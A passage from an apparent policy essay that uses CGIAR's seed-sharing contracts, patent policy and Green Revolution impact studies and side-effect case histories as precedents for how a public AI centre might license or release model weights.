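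The system also collects little of the information needed to pursue payments. Genebanks do not have to track individual samples. At the Governing Body's November 2025 meeting in Lima, Morocco proposed that the treaty's secretariat gather providers' information about their contracts and show it only to the Governing Body, in confidence where appropriate. Canada objected, and delegates deleted the clause.

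An AI centre should therefore not expect licence fees to end its dependence on donors. Finding out who owed it fees would be even harder, because a company can build a product on a model without telling anyone which model it used.

### The failure in Lima

The Lima meeting was supposed to finish the reform. A working group had met 14 times over 12 years and still disagreed about payments, the list of crops and genetic data. Most developing countries wanted every user to subscribe, while many rich countries wanted to keep the option of paying for single samples. Many rich countries also wanted the pool to cover all food crops, which made most developing countries uneasy because it would weaken their control over their own collections.

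The Governing Body decides by consensus, and on the last evening it could not agree on a compromise text. Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the reform, argued that the new contract would have opened up national collections in return for little improvement. The Bulletin reported that the process had come to a halt, while Down To Earth, in *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end*, expected talks to resume before the next session. Governments were still debating how to strengthen benefit-sharing when FAO launched its report *How the world shares its seeds* at the seventeenth UN biodiversity conference.

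The dispute over genetic data is the part of the talks most relevant to AI. Negotiators call this data "digital sequence information". They have not agreed on a definition, but the term roughly means the data that scientists get by reading an organism's DNA or RNA. A breeder can download the sequence of a useful gene from a public database and edit it into another plant without signing the seed contract. Like model weights, the sequence is a file that anyone can easily copy.

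Many rich countries opposed including sequence data in the seed contract, arguing that nobody had defined it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily coverage (2025), delegates in Lima did agree to note that the treaty's information system does not currently store such data or trace its use.

Governments had made more progress under the Convention on Biological Diversity. In November 2024, in Cali, Colombia, they set up the Cali Fund to collect money from companies that use sequence data commercially. CGIAR had argued for payments based on aggregate commercial value, and in the Plant Treaty talks it pressed for payments that did not depend on tracking each use. The same approach could work for AI. Governments could charge large AI companies a levy based on their revenue, without having to prove which company had used which public model. This would solve the problem of payment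 but would not prevent misuse, because the levy would not affect attackers without revenue.

Negotiators have spent twelve years discussing the 2006 contract without revising it, while sequencing has changed plant breeding. If an AI centre needed the consent of every member state to change its licence, it would soon be enforcing terms that nobody would still choose.

### Should a public centre own anything?

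Besides genebank seed, CGIAR's centres give away the new varieties, machines and software they produce. Their leaders and advisers argued for years about whether to patent these products, as David Jefferson recounts in *When Public Goods Go Private* (2024). The rice institute in the Philippines already held patents when CGIAR first reviewed the question in 1982. Its early patents included ones for a reaper and a chemical for flavouring food.

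Jefferson sorts the participants into three camps. The maximalists, who probably included a Monsanto representative, thought modern biotechnology would help the poor only if strong property rights encouraged companies to invest. The rejectionists, who were close to peasant and environmental movements, wanted CGIAR to work on technologies whose only market was the poor and to campaign against patents on plants and animals. The adaptationists, who were between the two, accepted private ownership in agricultural science as unavoidable and worried about the cost of lawyers.

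The adaptationists won, but the results were smaller than anyone had predicted. Between 2012 and 2021 the centres made 52 patent filings, many of them repeat filings for the same invention, and seven applications to protect plant varieties. By 2022 they had obtained three patents. Property rights neither brought in significant revenue nor transformed the centres' research. Jefferson still thinks the centres have changed, in that they now treat everything they invent as a potential asset and work more closely with agribusiness.

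A 1992 CGIAR discussion paper argued that a centre might need to patent an invention to stop someone else from patenting and restricting it. This argument applies well to AI, and an AI centre has a further reason to keep its rights. If it rejected property rights and put a model in the public domain, it could no longer use a licence to set conditions on the model's use. However, a CGIAR panel warned in 1998 that property rights could draw researchers towards products that sell.

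### CGIAR's exceptions to free release

CGIAR settled its policy in 2012 with its Principles on the Management of Intellectual Assets. Centres must share their results promptly and widely, and may patent a result only if the patent is needed to improve it or to get it to more of its intended users. The principles also allow two kinds of restrictive contract, which CGIAR (2013) explains with worked examples in its guidelines.

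Under a limited-exclusivity agreement, a centre gives one partner the sole right to sell something the centre has made. In one example, a centre has bred a promising variety that neither it nor the country's public agencies can afford to distribute. A few small seed companies are interested, but none will take the risk if rivals can sell the same seed. The centre may then give one of them an exclusive licence for a limited time. Public bodies in all countries must still be able to use the variety for non-commercial research, and everyone must have access to it in a food emergency. A centre that wants to drop either safeguard needs permission from CGIAR's central organisation, which has 30 days to decide.

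Restricted-use agreements cover technology that belongs to someone else. A centre may accept the owner's limits on where the resulting products can be distributed if it knows of no equivalent technology available on easier terms and the products will serve CGIAR's aims in the countries where they are allowed. The centre must also do its best to keep the technology out of its other work.

Limited-exclusivity agreements are far more common than restricted-use ones. Knowledge4Food's *Reconciling private rights and public goods* lists 116 and 21 respectively from 2012 to 2018, and the centres reported 41 and one in 2024. CIMMYT signed 40 of the 41. Those 40 let 37 companies and public bodies sell its maize hybrids for five years at a time. The restricted-use agreement gave IITA, the tropical agriculture institute in Nigeria, access to an American company's gene-editing tools.

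### The seed contract as a licence for weights

The table sets the main terms of the seed contract beside what an AI centre could write into a licence for published weights.

| Term | Seed contract | Possible licence for weights | How well it would carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Contracts for unfinished crosses identify the pooled seed | Developers name the model they started from | Well, among developers who publish their work |
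| Duties passed on | Each new recipient signs the same contract | Every copy and modified version carries the same licence | Fairly well, until someone passes on a copy without it |
| No enclosure | Nobody may restrict the seed as received | Nobody may claim exclusive rights over the original weights | Well |
| Payment | A share of sales if others cannot breed from the variety | A share of revenue if the new model stays secret | Poorly, because use is hard to detect |
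| Purpose | Research, breeding and training for food and agriculture | A list of forbidden uses | Well for companies, badly for criminals |
| Enforcement | FAO can demand information and seek arbitration | An international body does the same | Only against people it can identify |
| Recall | None | Users must delete their copies on request | Badly, because nobody can check |

The seed-sharing terms that would apply best to AI models are those meant to keep a shared resource open. They work on companies and universities, which sign contracts under their own names and would lose money or reputation if they broke them. A company that sells seed also makes evidence of any breach available, because FAO can ask for a sample. Selling an AI product makes evidence available in a similar way, although it is harder to tell what the product contains.

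Someone who uses a model to plan a chemical attack sells no product and may never tell anyone which model helped. A contract binds only those who accept it, so it would not bind a person who gets the weights from a leak or an anonymous website. Copyright might apply to that person, but it is doubtful whether it covers weights everywhere, since a computation produces them. Even a perfect legal claim would be of little use against someone already willing to commit a much worse crime.

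Seeds are hard to trace and recall too. An untraced wheat line may cost the Benefit-sharing Fund a royalty, and the system can tolerate many such losses, but a single untraced copy of a dangerous model could be enough to cause a disaster. Seed also takes a season and some land to multiply, while a computer can copy weights in minutes.

An AI centre could reasonably use terms like these for test sets, auditing tools and models with low marginal risk, where the main worry is that a company will take public work and restrict access to it. If the worry is misuse, the centre has to decide whether to release the weights at all, since no licence will help much afterwards.

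### Checking the seed but not the user

The strictest safety checks on seed come from plant-health law. Insects, fungi and viruses can travel with a shipment, so countries set quarantine rules for imports and national authorities issue health permits. The seed contract offers no guarantee of safety beyond what any attached health certificate describes, and the recipient is responsible for complying with the importing country's rules.

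CGIAR's centres have their own health units to do the testing. In 2024 these units tested 369,878 samples and found 29,911 of them, or 8.1 per cent, contaminated. The rate was highest, at 11.8 per cent, in material on its way into storage, much of which came straight from the field. Among samples ready for export, 3.6 per cent of those from the genebanks and 2 per cent of those from the breeding programmes failed. The units removed the failed samples and sent clean seed instead.

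None of these tests concerns the person who will receive the seed. CGIAR requires its genebanks to send legally available samples as soon as possible after a request. From 2019 to 2023, universities and research institutes, including national ones, received about 80 per cent of what the genebanks sent outside CGIAR, but 2 per cent went to the category CGIAR calls "individuals, unknown and other users". This policy is sensible for a genebank because a stranger can do little harm with healthy barley.

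An AI centre could test a model before release, much as a health unit tests seed. But a health unit usually looks for a known disease and can replace an infected sample with a clean one of the same variety. A model's dangerous knowledge may be inseparable from its useful knowledge, because the biology that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone trying to make a pathogen. The centre would have to know who was requesting such a model and why, and there is no experience of that in the seed system.

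Plant-health law offers one arrangement worth copying. The genebanks want to share, but government authorities outside CGIAR help decide whether a shipment is healthy enough to cross a border. An AI centre could likewise be required to get clearance from an outside body before publishing anything. However, while each importing country can make its own decision about seed, the first country to allow publication of a model's weights would in practice decide for all the others.

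### Do restricted-use agreements offer a precedent for staged access?

Under staged access, a developer first gives a model to vetted users and widens access only after further tests. A defender of CGIAR's approach could reply to the objections above that its centres already restrict some products when they have good reason, so a similar AI network could too.

The best example is TELA maize, which resists drought and insects. CIMMYT developed the varieties with technology from Monsanto, now part of Bayer, under a 2019 restricted-use agreement. The African Agricultural Technology Foundation seeks regulatory approval and sublicenses the maize only in countries that have approved it. In 2024 Nigeria approved four varieties, and the foundation then licensed six Nigerian seed companies to produce and sell them. This looks a lot like staged access, in which an intermediary releases the product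 to one country at a time. It also shows that a network committed to public goods can accept such an arrangement.

But CIMMYT accepted the restrictions because another company owned the technology. The rule on restricted use would not apply to a model that an AI centre had trained entirely by itself, however dangerous the model was. The centre would have to use the rule on limited exclusivity, which governs who may sell a product and normally requires access for public research bodies in every country. Those bodies could include laboratories that work for a hostile government. The centre could ask for an exemption, but the guidelines list factors such as funding and potential impact for the central organisation to consider, and do not mention danger to the public.

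The regulators also assess the maize, not its buyers. Once Nigeria has approved a variety, seed companies do not have to ask farmers how they intend to use it.

The seed contract's rules for unfinished material are a closer precedent. Breeders can choose who receives a cross that is still under development and can add their own conditions. They use this category heavily. ICARDA, the CGIAR centre for dry areas, has sent out about 950,000 such samples, most of what it has distributed under the treaty. A model still undergoing safety tests could have the same status. However, a breeder's discretion ends when the variety goes on sale, while an AI centre would need to keep its discretion for as long as the model remained dangerous.

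CIMMYT also benefits from the fact that most of the products it licenses are hybrids. Farmers who replant grain from hybrid maize get a weaker and less even crop, so they usually buy new seed each season, and the supplier keeps some control after the first sale. Published model weights don't degrade with use, so an AI centre would have to offer its model only through an API to keep similar control over its users.

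## Statistical studies of what the Green Revolution did

Farmers in developing countries have planted the centres' free varieties for about sixty years, long enough for economists to estimate the effect on harvests, incomes and health. No experiment gave the seeds to some countries and withheld them from others, so economists have to estimate by other means what would have happened without them. Most studies find large benefits, but some attribute them to CGIAR's centres, some to the new varieties regardless of who bred them, and others to the varieties together with fertiliser, irrigation and government support.

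### Prices and hunger without the new varieties

*The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) summarised a CGIAR-commissioned study of 11 food crops. Breeders in more than 100 countries released over 8,000 modern varieties of these crops between 1965 and 1998. For each crop, the researchers multiplied the share of land under modern varieties by the extra output those varieties gave. Evenson and Gollin then removed these gains from a model of world food markets to estimate what prices, planting and trade would have been without them.

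In one model, if developing countries had made no progress in crop breeding after 1965, food crops in 1999 would have cost 35 to 66 per cent more, and 32 to 42 million more young children would have been malnourished. Prices do not rise further in the model because farmers in rich countries respond by growing and exporting more.

That scenario removes the work of national breeders as well as the centres'. In another scenario, Evenson and Gollin removed only the centres and assumed that national breeders would have made up part of the loss by producing 25 to 50 per cent more varieties than they did. About 50 to 60 per cent of the Green Revolution would still have happened. This gives the centres a little under half of the credit, but their share depends heavily on how national breeders would have responded. The same study found that breeding material from the centres had raised national spending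 on breeding by about 15 per cent, so without the centres national breeders might have done less rather than more.

The centres achieved a lot for their size. They employed only about 3 per cent of the developing world's maize researchers and 4 per cent of its wheat researchers, but their breeders made the original cross for 36 per cent of the varieties, and another 22 per cent had an ancestor from a centre. Research systems in rich countries contributed almost no varieties directly.

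### How release dates stand in for an experiment

A market model assumes the gains from breeding, so it cannot be used to test whether the seeds caused them. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, looked for the effect in historical data from 90 developing countries. Comparing countries that adopted many new varieties with countries that adopted few would be misleading, because a capable government might spread new seeds and also build good roads and schools. The study therefore used differences that no country had chosen, based on the date when a centre released its first high-yielding variety of each crop and the crops each country was already growing.

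The centres released new varieties of wheat in 1965 and of rice and maize in 1966, but none of barley until 1979, sorghum until 1983, cassava until 1984 or yams until 1990. Wheat, rice and maize came first largely because scientists in rich countries had been improving them for decades, while breeders of cassava and millet had much less earlier work to build on. The seeds were free and farmers could multiply them, so a new variety became available to nearly all developing countries at once. A country that grew mostly rice in 1960 could therefore plant new varieties of its main crop almost two decades before a country that grew mostly cassava, for reasons that had little to do with either government.

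Gollin and colleagues first measured the effect on each crop by comparing its yield, before and after the release date, with the yields of other crops in the same country and year. The other crops included nine that breeders had largely ignored, such as quinoa and fonio. The comparison cancelled out the effect of a drought or the arrival of tractors if it changed all yields in a country by the same proportion. Yields of the improved crops and the others followed the same trend before the release dates. Ten years after release, yields of the improved crops had risen 9 per cent relative to the others, and after forty years they had risen 75 per cent.

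Gollin and colleagues then predicted how much each country's yields would gain from new varieties, given the crops it grew from 1961 to 1964. They used this early mix because what farmers planted later might itself reflect good government or rising wealth. On average, the study found, new varieties raised cereal yields by about 1.3 per cent a year after release and root-crop yields by about 0.9 per cent. At those rates, a country that grew only rice would have gained 77 per cent by 2010, after 44 years of improvement. One that grew only cassava would have gained 26 per cent, after 26 years, and one that grew equal values of both would have gained about 52 per cent.

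Finally, they tested whether countries with larger predicted gains later grew richer, giving the gains more weight where more people worked in farming. Before 1965, incomes in countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize grew at about the same rate as elsewhere. About ten years later, their incomes began to grow faster. The population results are less clear, because the method requires both groups to have had similar population growth before 1965, and the specialised countries were already growing faster. When they adjusted for this, they found a slightly larger reduction in population.

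The method gives a wrong estimate if something else helped the same countries at the same time. Rice-growing countries are concentrated in Asia, and several Asian economies industrialised quickly in these decades. The similar income trends before 1965 are reassuring, but they cannot rule out a separate cause that began later.

### What a delay would have cost

By 2010 the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent in the average country, not counting gains from farmers moving to better crops or land. Gollin and colleagues used their estimates to calculate how the developing world would have looked in 2010 if the Green Revolution had come later or not at all.

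| Outcome in 2010 | Ten-year delay | 25-year delay | No Green Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-crop yields | 15% lower | 33% lower | 49% lower |
| Income per person | 17% lower | 36% lower | 51% lower |
| Population | 4% higher | 10% higher | 18% higher |

They consider the last column an overestimate, because companies or national institutes would probably have made the same advances eventually. They find a delay of at least ten years more plausible. Such a delay would have cost $1,273 per person in 2010, or $392 in today's least developed countries, and a total of $83 trillion since 1965. It would also have left the developing world with 223 million more people.

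Income rises by more than yields in these estimates because workers left farms for more productive jobs. Families also had fewer children, which raised the working-age share of the population and accounts for about a fifth of the effect on income.

The income estimate is much less secure than the one for yields. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Jacob Moscona, similar in design, that found no evidence of a rise in national income. Moscona found that the new varieties helped farming but shrank manufacturing, the opposite of what Gollin and colleagues' explanation requires. Gollin also sat on CGIAR's panel for assessing its own impact while he was writing early drafts of his paper. The paper is careful and shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, but people with ties to CGIAR produced much of the evidence in CGIAR's favour.

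### Infant deaths and farm chemicals

Von der Goltz and colleagues applied a similar idea on a much finer scale. They placed survey records of about 600,000 rural births in 37 countries between 1961 and 2000 on crop maps with squares about 10 kilometres wide. They scored each square using its mix of crops and the share of the country's land under modern varieties for each crop. If modern varieties covered 80 per cent of a country's wheat land and 20 per cent of its sorghum land, a square that was half wheat and half sorghum would score 50 per cent. The researchers tested whether infant deaths fell faster where the score rose faster, after allowing for each country's general trend.

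The spread of modern crop varieties reduced infant mortality by an estimated 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality fell from 18 to 8 per cent of births over the period, so the varieties would explain between a quarter and a half of the fall. The effect was larger for boys and for poor households. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* converts the estimate to 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted a year by 2000.

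Two of the study's three crop maps date from around 2000, so they partly show what farmers planted because of the new varieties. The third goes back to the early 1960s but covers only wheat, rice and maize. A separate study of Indian districts by Bharadwaj, Fenske, Kala and Mirza (2018) found an effect of similar size, which gives the result some support.

The new varieties did best with plenty of fertiliser, and some of it washed into rivers and wells. *Seasonal effects of water quality* (Brainerd and Menon, 2014) combined Indian water records with three national health surveys conducted between 1992 and 2006. Farmers apply fertiliser early in the growing season, but those in northern states mainly sow wheat in winter, while those in southern and eastern states mainly sow rice in summer. Two children conceived in the same month in different states could therefore face very different levels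 of contamination. Brainerd and Menon predicted contamination from sowing dates and crop areas, then related children's health only to the predicted part.

Children conceived when the water contained more fertiliser chemicals were more likely to die in infancy, especially in the first month. Those who survived were shorter and lighter for their age. The children of poor, uneducated rural women suffered most. Riley (2012) reports in *Unit 4 Macro* that an earlier version of the research found that a 10 per cent increase in these chemicals raised the likelihood of infant death by about 4.6 per cent.

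This method assumes that the sowing season affects babies only through the water. Brainerd and Menon checked other explanations, including seasonal disease. But women make up more than half of India's rural farm workforce, and pregnant women may also suffer from handling chemicals or from heavier work at sowing time. They also had to use state averages for water quality, because the surveys did not give each family's district.

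Both health findings can be true. Von der Goltz and colleagues measured the net effect in the places that grew the new varieties, so their estimate already subtracts the harm that fertiliser did there. But rivers also carry fertiliser to villages that grow little wheat or rice. Comparing villages with and without the new crops misses this harm, and may exaggerate the benefit, because the pollution worsens health in the villages without them.

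### Land and inequality

Higher yields can reduce the land farmers need for the same harvest, but they can also encourage farmers to clear more land by making each field more profitable. Gollin and colleagues found that countries with larger predicted gains used less land for food crops than they otherwise would have. Stevenson and colleagues (2013) used a model of world trade to estimate that, without the improved varieties, farmers would have cultivated 18 to 27 million more hectares in 2004, including about 2 million hectares cleared from forest. This estimate is far lower than the figure obtained by dividing today's harvest by the yields of the 1960s, which ignores that people buy less food when it costs more.

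In *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003), Evenson and Gollin found that consumers generally gained from cheaper food, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did. A farmer whose land did not suit the new wheat got a lower price for the same harvest. Katie Mantell reported for the news site SciDev.Net that some farmers lost income.

Donald Freebairn (1995) reviewed more than 300 studies from the 1970s and 1980s. Of those with a conclusion about inequality, about 80 per cent reported that it had increased. Western authors writing general essays were more likely to reach this conclusion than Asian authors doing local case studies. Freebairn's figure is therefore a count of opinions, some better founded than others, and does not measure how much inequality grew.

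### Seeds, policy and weather

Many historians think the standard story credits seeds for gains that had other causes. *Solving "Second-Generation Development Problems"* (2024), a history of CGIAR's centre for dryland crops, discusses the March 1968 speech in which William Gaud, the head of USAID, proclaimed a "Green Revolution" and credited the record harvests to new seeds, fertiliser, new attitudes among farmers and new policies. The historian Nick Cullather argues that the term gave "an artificial coherence" to two decades of scattered and often conflicting efforts. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argues that drought in the mid-1960s made India's next harvests look more miraculous than they were, and that its food output grew no faster after the new seeds than before.

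It is hard to separate the effects of the new varieties from those of fertiliser, because the use of both grew at the same time. Brainerd and Menon cite figures for India showing that in the two years after 1966–67, the share of wheat land under new varieties rose from 4 to 30 per cent and the use of nitrogen fertiliser rose by about 80 per cent.

Weather and existing trends are unlikely to explain the results of Gollin and colleagues, who compared crops within the same country and year and found matching trends before the release dates. The timing of yield gains in Mexico and India is further evidence against these explanations. Mexican farmers had improved wheat first, and yields began to rise there in the 1950s, but only in the late 1960s in India.

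The method deals less well with government policy. When a government subsidised fertiliser for wheat and rice, or guaranteed a price for them, it helped those crops more than lentils, and the difference is counted as an effect of the seeds. This is partly justified, because traditional wheat tended to fall over when heavily fertilised, while the new short-stemmed wheat stayed upright, so the subsidies would have achieved less without the seeds. But the 17 per cent loss of income is still an estimate for the seeds and the policies combined, and nobody knows how much the seeds would have achieved alone.

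Only two of the results are attempts to isolate the centres' effect: Evenson and Gollin's scenario without the centres, and the ten-year delay, whose length is an informed guess. The estimates of infant mortality cover modern varieties from all breeders, including those outside the centres. The findings on water concern fertiliser, which the Indian government subsidised heavily.

The Crawford Fund and its American partner cite two broader estimates in their 2026 critique: a return of 10 to 1 on CGIAR's crop breeding, and a benefit of $47 billion a year from crop technologies developed with the centres and now used on 221 million hectares. The $47 billion comes from decades of earlier research, some of it by national partners, so dividing it by CGIAR's yearly budget of about $1 billion would not give the return on that budget. The 10 to 1 return is for breeding, the work CGIAR is best at,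 and its other programmes, or further spending on breeding, may not return as much.

### Average benefits and rare disasters

There is strong evidence that giving crop varieties away did a great deal of good. Even if the centres deserve only half the credit, and the true effect on income was a tenth of Gollin and colleagues' estimate, the benefits would still far exceed the cost of the research. This supports freely releasing AI tools that, like seeds, are useful to many people and hard to turn into weapons.

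But the new seeds had to be adapted to local conditions to spread widely. According to Evenson and Gollin, the first modern rice varieties would have spread to only about 35 per cent of the Indian rice land they considered. Later breeding for local pests and conditions raised this to more than 80 per cent. In sub-Saharan Africa, breeders tried to save time in the 1960s and 1970s by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America, but most farmers did not adopt them. An AI centre could make the same mistake if it published a general model and left poor countries to adapt it to their own languages and needs.

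The centre would also have to judge benefits by the same standard as marginal risk. If another developer would publish an equally capable model six months later, the centre's release would bring both the benefits and the dangers forward by six months. The Green Revolution estimates are so large partly because the alternative was a delay of ten years or more.

None of these studies tests for rare catastrophes. They estimate average effects over several decades, and a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a two-in-three chance of not happening in forty years. The studies compare places that were more exposed to the new varieties with places that were less exposed, so their estimates would not reflect a disaster that hurt all of them equally.

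This matters less for seeds, because most of the known damage from intensive farming, such as polluted water, pest outbreaks and falling water tables, is regional and builds up over years. If someone used a published AI model to make a contagious pathogen, the disease could spread to countries where nobody had downloaded the model, and the average benefit of better wheat does not help estimate how likely that is.

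## Case histories of the Green Revolution's side effects

Averages over many countries can hide how a particular release went wrong. Four cases show the details: planthopper outbreaks in Asian rice, falling groundwater in north-west India, a maize epidemic in the United States, and pasture grasses that became weeds. Historians and scientists have studied these cases closely because they went badly, while thousands of varieties from the same decades have no case history. These cases can therefore show how harm arose and how people dealt with it, but not how often a free release causes harm.

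### Planthoppers and insecticides

The brown planthopper is an insect about three millimetres long that sucks sap from rice and, in large numbers, kills it. According to *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015), it was once so unimportant that the two main 1960s textbooks on Asian rice pests had no picture of it. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs and a generation takes only 22 days, but in unsprayed fields spiders and other predators usually keep the numbers low.

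The planthopper outbreaks began on the experimental farm of the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), the CGIAR centre in the Philippines. Sogawa (2015), in *Planthopper Outbreaks in Different Paddy Ecosystems in Asia*, traces them to 1962, when IRRI started spraying against stemborers, caterpillars that tunnel into rice stems. Planthoppers first damaged rice there in 1964, two years before the institute released its first high-yielding variety. The spray killed the planthoppers' predators but not their eggs, which lie inside the plant. It wore off before the eggs hatched, so the young planthoppers hatched into a field with few predators.

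Indonesia's government promoted the new rice as a package with fertiliser and pesticide. Farmers who bought seed on credit through a village cooperative had to take all three. In some areas, officials cut down the crops of farmers who had not planted the latest varieties. The government paid 85 per cent of the cost of the pesticides. In the wet season of 1976–77, planthoppers infested 350,000 hectares on Java, despite the use of about 6,000 tons of insecticide.

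IRRI responded by breeding rice that planthoppers could not easily feed on. By 1980 it had put two resistance genes into a total of 19 varieties, but planthoppers soon overcame 16 of them. Sogawa partly blames the screening test, in which researchers put seedlings in a box with young planthoppers and kept the least damaged seedlings. They therefore selected plants with a single strong resistance gene and rejected those with several weaker defences, which would have lasted longer in the field.

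One variety, IR36, had both kinds of protection. Indonesia planted it on more than 70 per cent of its rice land and became self-sufficient in rice in 1984. But the price of IR36 fell because of its poor quality and a glut, and farmers switched to varieties that had the same resistance gene but not the other defences. In 1985 and 1986 planthoppers destroyed about 275,000 hectares. Sogawa's account is more plausible than Thorburn's claim that varieties based on another IRRI rice, IR64, failed. IR64 came out only in 1985 and then resisted planthoppers for two decades.

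The government was slow to learn how bad the damage was, because severe outbreaks embarrassed the officials responsible for an area, and each level of the bureaucracy reported smaller losses than the one below. It found out only after farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother and the national planning agency investigated. In October 1986 scientists took matchboxes of insects and spiders into the president's office to explain what was happening. On 5 November he banned 57 insecticide products from rice fields. Peter Kenmore, who ran FAO's rice pest programme, told the journalist Elizabeth Pisani that "there was a catastrophic bang and we found ourselves with a presidential decree". By 1989 the government had also ended its pesticide subsidies.

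The decree also made integrated pest management national policy. Farmers using this method protect predators, check their fields regularly and spray only when a particular pest is doing serious damage. The first training courses taught it badly, and fewer than a quarter of participating farmers entered a rice field during them. From 1989 a new programme ran field schools, in which about 25 farmers met weekly for a season and often compared a sprayed plot with one they managed themselves. Farmers who attended cut their spraying from 2.8 times a season to less than once, and their yields were slightly higher than other farmers'. Keener farmers may have been more likely to attend, but the results at least suggest that spraying less did not reduce their yields.

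More than a million farmers had attended by 1999, when the programme ended. The government then loosened pesticide controls, and imports rose from $50 million in 2000 to almost $300 million in 2012. Planthoppers returned in large numbers from 2009. Thorburn thinks the new losses may have matched those of 1985–86, but he warns that Indonesian crop statistics are poor. *Letting nature manage its battles*, in IRRI's magazine Rice Today, gives a much lower figure of just over 25,000 hectares on Java in 2010.

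IRRI could have recognised the danger earlier. In the late 1970s, Dyck, Misra and colleagues reported in *Ecology of the brown planthopper in the tropics* that planthoppers often multiplied after spraying. They sprayed some of their own test plots to get more planthoppers. Yet they thought it "improbable" that insecticides were a major cause of the outbreaks, because most farmers used so little, and they had almost no data on what insecticides did to predators in farmers' fields. Kenmore supplied the missing evidence in 1980 with on-farm experiments, some of which kept predators away from the planthoppers.

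In *The role of biodiversity in the dynamics and management of insect pests*, Way and Heong (1994) found that irrigated rice in the tropics rarely needs insecticide. One of them was an IRRI scientist, and the institute's earlier review had concluded the opposite. IRRI cut its own insecticide use by at least 90 per cent, and planthopper damage disappeared from its farm.

Sogawa blames outbreaks in southern India mainly on the seeds rather than on insecticides, because imported varieties that planthoppers could easily attack had replaced local ones that had evolved alongside the insect. Farmers could change varieties again the next season, but the insects kept their ability to attack resistant rice. Planthoppers in the Philippines could still attack rice with one of IRRI's early resistance genes many years after farmers had stopped planting such rice.

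### Groundwater in north-west India

The plant scientist M. S. Swaminathan, a leading promoter of the Green Revolution in India, warned about its side effects almost immediately. In a January 1968 speech, which he quotes at length in *Science and Our Agricultural Future*, he predicted that careless pumping would soon exhaust India's groundwater. He also warned against indiscriminate pesticide use and against planting one or two varieties over large areas. The future donors of CGIAR met in Italy the following year to discuss the problems that might follow bigger harvests. They talked mainly about markets, trade and social unrest (*Solving “Second-Generation Development Problems”*), and eventually responded with more crop research.

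In Punjab and Haryana, farmers began replacing maize, millet and pulses with rice around 1970. Rice needs far more water, and the state supplied cheap electricity to pump it. Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *Strongly heterogeneous patterns of groundwater depletion in Northwestern India* that the number of tube wells (narrow drilled wells with pumps) rose from about 100,000 in 1960 to 1.27 million in 2008. Government price supports also encouraged farmers to grow wheat and rice, according to India Water Portal's *Impact of agricultural subsidies on groundwater stress in India*.

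Joshi and colleagues combined records from 4,417 observation wells to estimate how much groundwater the two states had lost. Storage rose slightly between 1974 and 2001. Between 2002 and 2010 it fell by 24 to 32 cubic kilometres, depending on whether they used measurements from after or before the monsoon. The early rise need not contradict Swaminathan, because a regional total can rise while storage falls in some districts. IRRI's *Experts warn unresolved hydrological challenges threatening Northwestern India’s agri future* (2026) describes severe depletion in some parts of the region and waterlogging in others.

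Nobody routinely recorded where farmers drilled or how much they pumped. The scale of the groundwater loss across the region became clear only after 2002, when satellites began to detect it through small changes in the Earth's gravity. By then millions of families depended on the rice. In 2025 Punjab pumped out 26.27 billion cubic metres of groundwater, 56 per cent more than the official sustainable limit, according to NDTV's *Punjab's Farmers Dig Deeper As Groundwater Levels Keep Falling*. The Byrd Center's *Study Highlights Decline in Water Storage in the Indus Basin* reports that the annual loss of stored water in the wider Indus basin more than tripled after 2015.

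Officials have tried to persuade farmers to go back to maize, which needs about 80 per cent less groundwater than rice if they sow it in the rainy season. But The Secretariat's *India's Groundwater Crisis Deepens* reports only about 20,000 hectares of maize in Punjab, against nearly 3.1 million hectares of rice. In March 2026 IRRI and a local university were still holding meetings to look for a solution.

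The centres helped make intensive rice farming attractive, but they did not set the price of electricity or rice. Swaminathan's warning did not solve the problem because those who could have acted on it had strong reasons not to. A government that raised electricity prices would have angered farmers at once, while the benefit of a fuller aquifer would have come years later.

### A hidden weakness in American maize

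The southern corn leaf blight of 1970 is the clearest example of damage from genetic uniformity. American seed companies and public breeders had developed the affected maize before CGIAR was founded in 1971, so the blight was not the result of a CGIAR crop programme.

To make hybrid seed, a company has to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. For decades companies paid workers to pull off the tassels, which produce the pollen. In the 1950s they began to use plants that produced no working pollen because of a trait called Texas cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and maize inherits it almost entirely from the mother. Breeders could therefore cross many different fathers with mothers that all had the same cytoplasm. By 1970 about 85 per cent of American maize had Texas cytoplasm, although farmers were buying many hybrids from competing companies.

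A new strain of a common fungus made a poison to which maize with Texas cytoplasm was unusually sensitive. The disease spread from the southern states to the Midwest in a single summer and destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that such maize was especially vulnerable to the fungus, so breeders could have foreseen the danger, but they had seen little damage at home and the trait saved a lot of money.

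The companies corrected the problem quickly compared with the other cases. They went back to removing tassels, and by 1972 they had replaced most of the vulnerable seed. They could do this because they still had the older breeding lines and because farmers buy new hybrid seed every year.

*Crop Genetic Diversity under the CGIAR Lens* quotes an expert group's conclusion that American crops were "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable". CGIAR's rice was also uniform in some ways. Thorburn notes that almost all the short-stemmed varieties had the same dwarfing gene, from one Taiwanese rice, and that three-quarters of Indonesia's high-yielding varieties descended from the same maternal parent. No comparable epidemic has resulted from the shared dwarfing gene. Planthoppers also did not fully adapt to IR36 during years when it covered most of Indonesia's rice land. Uniformity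 makes a large failure possible, but it does damage only if a pest or disease can exploit a weakness in what the crops share.

### Pasture grasses that became weeds

Gamba grass is an African grass that grows up to four metres tall. Australian agricultural agencies brought it to the Northern Territory in the 1930s as possible cattle feed, and ranchers planted it widely from the 1980s. It escaped into the surrounding savanna, where it fuels fires up to eight times as intense as those in native grass. These fires kill trees and make room for more gamba grass. Ecologists and land managers warned about the damage, and the territory declared gamba grass a weed in 2008. Workers can remove small patches, but the grass is now too widespread to eradicate.

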